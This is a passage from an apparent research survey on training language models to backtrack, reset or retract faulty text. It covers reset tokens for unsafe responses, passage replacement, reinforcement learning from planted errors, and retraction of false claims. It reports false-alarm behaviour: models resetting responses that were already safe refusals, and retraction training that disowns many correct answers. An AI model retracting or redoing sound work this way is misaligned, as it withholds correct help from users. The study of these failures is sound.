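On web text, adding backspaces to ordinary training did not improve the score on MAUVE, a measure of how closely generated text resembles human text. Ordinary training scored 0.85, ordinary training with backspaces 0.84, and SequenceMatch 0.91. The new objective therefore mattered more than the ability to delete. That objective penalizes unusual text, not false text, so it does little to train the model to delete a normal phrase like "She won it for".

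### Starting the response again

In *Backtracking Improves Generation Safety*, Zhang, Chi and colleagues (2024), a different group from the one that studied snowballing, trained models to abandon an unsafe response and begin a new one. The model writes a reset token, and the program hides everything before it from the user. That text stays in the model's input, unlike in SequenceMatch.

Each training example combines a prompt $x$, the beginning of an unsafe response $y^-$, and a safe response $y^+$. A safety classifier picks a beginning that is already recognizably unsafe. The loss has two parts:

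$$\mathcal{L} = -\log p(\text{reset}, y^+ \mid x, \text{start of } y^-) \;-\; \log p(y^+ \mid x)$$

The first part teaches the model to retract a bad start, and the second teaches it to start well.

The same design could be applied to the invented example of the woman who never won the prize:

| Part of the example | Text | Counts towards the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Question | What did she win the prize for? | No |
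| Faulty opening | She won it for her early novels. | No |
| Signal | (the reset token) | Yes |
| New response | She never won the prize. Her early novels only reached the shortlist. | Yes |

If the loss included the faulty opening, training would make that opening more likely, and the model would learn to make the mistake before retracting it. Masking avoids this by leaving the opening's tokens out of the loss. The tokens remain in the input, so the model can still learn what a mistake looks like. *Reflective Recovery* (2026) masks errors in reasoning for the same reason.

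The model would also need examples where the premise is true and the response continues without a reset. Otherwise it could learn to reset after any sentence that begins "She won it for".

In the safety experiments, this first stage of training barely worked, as Llama 3 8B used the reset token in 0.2% of its responses to the test prompts. Zhang and colleagues then added preference training, which shows a model pairs of responses and makes the better one more likely relative to the worse one. In some pairs, the better response was an unsafe start followed by a reset and a safe response, and the worse one was the full unsafe response. In others, the better response was safe and uninterrupted, and the worse one started safely but reset and became unsafe.

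| Model | Unsafe responses, ordinary → reset training | Responses with a reset | General quality (out of 10), ordinary → reset training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 10.8% → 6.1% | 60.6% | 5.20 → 4.96 |
| Llama 3 8B | 5.2% → 1.5% | 49.9% | 6.68 → 7.12 |

(The paper's abstract gives 6.1% for the ordinary Llama model, but its results table gives 5.2%.)

Llama reset half its responses, although the ordinary version gave unsafe responses to only about one prompt in 20. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that some resets were false alarms. In one example, the model had already refused a request, then reset and refused it again. The training pairs help explain this, because they penalize a reset that leads to an unsafe response but not one that replaces a safe response with another. The researchers mention that they could have added pairs to penalize these unnecessary resets, but they didn't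 try it.

These false alarms slowed responses more than they reduced their quality. On the safety prompts, users waited about a second longer for the first visible word, and the system produced useful text about 12% more slowly. On ordinary requests, the models almost never reset. About 90% of the training data was general conversation. An early attempt with equal amounts of safety and general data made the models much less helpful without making them meaningfully safer.

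### Replacing only the faulty part

Starting again is wasteful when only one sentence in a long answer is faulty. *BSAFE* (Sel, Li and colleagues, 2025) trained models to repeat the faulty passage between special tokens, write a replacement and continue. The method was tested on 100 responses that turned unsafe partway through. Gemma 2 9B trained this way continued unsafely in 9% of cases, compared with 45% for a version trained to start again and 52% for the ordinary instruction-tuned model. The method left Gemma's math scores unchanged.

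Math scores can miss a decline in other abilities, though. *Reinforcement Learning with Backtracking Feedback* (Sel, Keshava and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by an overlapping group, found that BSAFE's training data had made a model's chat responses much worse. A judge model preferred them to those of an ordinary instruction-tuned model only 28.2% of the time. The follow-up therefore built its examples by taking a good answer from the model itself and inserting a violation at a random point, so that the original answer shows exactly how much to delete and how to continue. With these examples, the judge preferred the trained model's responses 49.4% of the time, so almost no quality was lost.

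The newer system is also simpler. The model writes a token that means "go back by $X$ tokens", and the program removes that many tokens from what the user sees. After some initial training on examples, the model trains on its own responses, with a second model as the critic that assigns rewards.

| What the model does | Reward |
|---|---|
| Writes a safe response without going back | +1 |
| Removes a real violation and continues well | +1 |
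| Removes a real violation but continues badly | −0.2 |
| Removes text that was fine | −0.5 |
| Leaves a violation in place | −1 |

These numbers determine how likely a violation must be before the model should go back. If the model gives a passage a probability $q$ of being a violation and can always continue well, going back has an average reward of $1.5q - 0.5$ and carrying on has an average reward of $1 - 2q$. Going back is therefore the better choice once $q$ exceeds about 43%. A higher penalty for false alarms would raise that threshold.

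On a set of harmful requests, instruction-tuned Gemma 2 and Llama 3 models responded unsafely 24–28% of the time. Models trained with this method did so 1–2% of the time, and their general knowledge and math scores changed by no more than about half a point.

When the researchers prevented one of the trained models from retracting text, its rate of unsafe responses rose from 1% to 18%, close to the original model's 24%. The training had taught it to retract bad passages much more than to avoid writing them. This makes sense, because the training rewards a corrected violation as much as a response that never contained one.

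Removing the passage that states a false premise might not be enough to correct an answer, because later sentences can depend on that premise. In Liao and Li's experiments with diffusion models, the reasoning left on the canvas often brought the old answer back. But text left in the input doesn't always have that effect on a model trained to reject it. Zhang and colleagues found that responses after a reset were almost always safe, even though the abandoned text was still in the input.

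### Going back one step in a calculation

Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Step Back to Leap Forward*, taught models to backtrack while solving number puzzles. (They are not the group that tested recovery from unhelpful thoughts.) The model must combine four numbers to reach a target, such as 24 from 2, 3, 5 and 9. One solution is 9 − 5 = 4, then 2 × 3 = 6, then 4 × 6 = 24. If the model starts with 9 + 5 = 14, it can't reach 24 with the numbers that remain.

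Half of the 500,000 training examples were correct solutions. The rest consisted of the start of a correct solution, one bad step and a backtrack token. If $u$ is the correct start and $e$ the bad step, the loss for one of these is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{back}} = -\log p(u \mid x) - \log p(\text{backtrack} \mid x, u, e)$$

There is no term for predicting $e$, so this is the same mask as in the prize example. Some bad steps were dead ends, and others contained false arithmetic or used numbers that weren't available.

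To answer a puzzle, a program samples $N$ continuations from the trained model and sets aside those with a backtrack token. It can then take some of these back by one step and try again, for $b$ rounds. It returns the candidate to which the model assigns the highest probability. The table shows accuracy on new puzzles whose target numbers had appeared in training.

| Training and decoding method | Llama 3.2-1B | Llama 3.2-3B |
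|---|---|---|
| Correct solutions only, greedy decoding | 28.6% | 34.0% |
| Correct solutions only, beam search | 31.7% | 35.8% |
| With backtracking examples, greedy decoding | 28.9% | 27.6% |
| With backtracking examples, 32 samples, no going back | 70.7% | 60.2% |
| With backtracking examples, 32 samples, one round of going back | 73.5% | 64.1% |

The paper's main result is a gain of more than 40 points, but backtracking contributes only about three or four of them with 32 samples, and fewer with eight. Most of the gain comes from sampling many attempts and discarding those the model marks as bad. Under greedy decoding, training on the backtracking examples made no real difference to the smaller model and made the larger one worse. The model had learned to recognize bad steps, but this helped only when combined with the program's search.

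Yang and colleagues then trained the models on correct solutions that the search had found. After three rounds, greedy decoding with the 1-billion-parameter model was more accurate than the search. The model had become better at choosing its steps, so it had less need to take them back. This last stage relied on a checker to identify the correct solutions.

### Rewarding recovery from a bad start

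In reinforcement learning, a model tries a problem many times and becomes more likely to write the kinds of responses that earned a reward. It needs no example of a good correction, only a way to score the result. A common version compares several attempts at the same question, giving attempt $i$ the weight

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

where $r_i$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If every attempt is right, all the weights are zero and the model learns nothing. It therefore gets little practice at recovering from mistakes on questions it nearly always answers correctly.

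Kim, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 to continue from its own rare mistakes. They used 2,147 math questions that the model answered correctly at least 121 times out of 128. For each question, they took one wrong attempt and cut it off at a point from which the model reached the right answer about half the time. They then trained the model to finish these attempts, rewarding it for correct answers.

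Average accuracy on five sets of math problems rose from 40.6% to 44.5%, compared with 40.7% after ordinary reinforcement learning on the same questions. Training on an equal number of harder questions reached 44.0% but had a very different effect on recovery. Kim and colleagues measured recovery on 131 questions by giving each model the first 30% of one of its own wrong or correct solutions.

| Model | No supplied start | Wrong start | Correct start | Gap between starts |
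|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 50.3% | 38.3% | 70.3% | 32.0 points |
| Ordinary training, same questions | 51.9% | 38.8% | 68.4% | 29.6 points |
| Ordinary training, harder questions | 53.1% | 36.2% | 72.2% | 36.0 points |
| Training from wrong starts | 53.4% | 46.9% | 65.5% | 18.6 points |

Training from wrong starts reduced binding, shown in the last column, by more than 40%. Wrong starts bound the model less, but it also made worse use of correct ones. It seems to have learned to rely less on its earlier text in general, and became only partly better at telling good text from bad. Kim and colleagues call this a mild trade-off, which is fair for these problems because overall accuracy rose.

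In *DenoiseRL*, Xu, Xiao and colleagues (2026) took the wrong starts from a different, weaker model and adjusted their length for each question to keep the success rate near 75%. Average accuracy rose by 1.9 to 2.6 points over ordinary reinforcement learning. Correct starts from the same weak model lowered accuracy, so supplying a start isn't enough to produce the gain. Some of the gain may come from disturbance alone, because starts made of random tokens produced about a third of it in one comparison (0.9 of 2.6 points).

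Planting errors of opposite kinds may be the most relevant training design for false premises. *Large Reasoning Models Learn Better Alignment from Flawed Thinking* (Peng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) began the model's reasoning for it, too permissively on some harmful requests and too cautiously on some harmless ones. The model earned a high reward only by overriding the planted reasoning, so neither constant refusal nor constant compliance would work. Average safety scores were 12.3% higher than with ordinary reinforcement learning on openly harmful requests and 21.0% higher on disguised ones, while helpfulness on harmless requests was 7.8% higher. Math performance held up, although none of the math problems in training had planted reasoning. *Self-ReSET* (2026) instead uses unsafe reasoning that the model itself produced earlier in training.

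### Does ordinary reinforcement learning teach this anyway?

Models trained only to reach right answers start to write things like "Wait, that's wrong" without being shown examples. Peng and colleagues describe this as emergent behavior in models such as DeepSeek-R1. *FAPO* (2025) also calls self-correction a mechanism that evolves during reinforcement learning. This is plausible because a solution that goes wrong and recovers gets the same reward as one that was right throughout, and a higher reward than one that stays wrong.

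There is less evidence that this training makes models better at recovering. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, the model recovered from a wrong start about as well after ordinary reinforcement learning as before, or slightly worse. But it had already learned from DeepSeek-R1's outputs, so it may have picked up most of what such training can teach. d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro found that changes of strategy didn't become more common during training.

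Models can also recover from errors without specialized training. *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (2025) found that Qwen 2.5 72B and Llama 3.3 70B, which are not reasoning models, recovered from planted errors in competition math about as often as the reasoning model QwQ. Reasoning models still have trouble with bad starts. In *Learning from Peers in Reasoning Models* (2025), their accuracy fell by nearly 20% when the first 15% of the response came from a wrong solution.

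### Would the skill carry over to false premises?

None of these experiments used questions with false premises, so it is unknown whether a model that learned to retract bad math or unsafe text would also retract "She won it for her early novels."

Training a model to take back false statements may be difficult because they are hard to detect. In math, a program can compare the final answer with a known one, and in safety training, a classifier can usually recognize a violation from the text alone. But a false statement about a prize looks just like a true one. Zhang and colleagues warn that invented facts and reasoning errors could be harder to recognize than unsafe text.

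The closest test on facts is Yang and Jia's *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?* (2025). They asked models questions such as who is a politician born in New York City, and collected wrong answers such as Hillary Clinton. They kept only the answers that the model contradicted when asked separately, for instance by giving Clinton's correct birthplace. Then they let the model continue from its wrong answer. Llama 3.1-8B retracted 26% of these answers, and two other models retracted 11% and 13%.

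Llama usually stopped right after the name, which was one obstacle to retraction. Adding the word "is" made it continue and raised the share of wrong answers it retracted from 26% to 57%. But this didn't help on questions that asked for the child of a celebrity's parent.

Yang and Jia next trained Llama to follow each answer with a statement that it was or wasn't correct. On new questions of the same kind, it retracted 85% of its wrong answers, but the share of its retractions that were justified fell from 90% to 78%. About half the test answers were wrong, so the model retracted roughly 24% of its correct answers, up from 3%. Training worked better on the celebrity questions, where the model retracted 90% of its wrong answers and 90% of its retractions were justified.

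A false alarm rate of 24% would be a serious problem in ordinary use, where most answers are right. If one answer in ten were wrong and the other rates stayed the same, about 70% of the model's retractions would be mistaken. Methods that check premises before answering have the same weakness.

Another experiment by Yang and Jia gives some reason to expect retraction training to transfer to other kinds of mistakes. Using trivia questions, they found a direction in Llama's hidden states that separates answers the model treats as true from those it treats as false. Steering towards "false" at the end of an answer made retraction much more common, and the same direction still controlled retraction after the training. When they applied it at the point of a mistake in a math word problem, the model went on to reach the right answer in 20% of cases. Retracting a fact and retracting a calculation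 may therefore depend partly on the same mechanism. But the researchers had to know where the mistake was, and a model that has accepted a false premise may not register a mistake.

A reward for correcting false premises would need labels showing which premises are false. People could write matched questions with true and false premises. The planted openings could then include some that accept false claims and some that wrongly deny true ones, following the design by Peng and colleagues. For snowballed claims, the model's own answers when asked about each claim separately could supply some of the labels. Those answers wouldn't help with a false premise that the model also affirms when asked about it separately.
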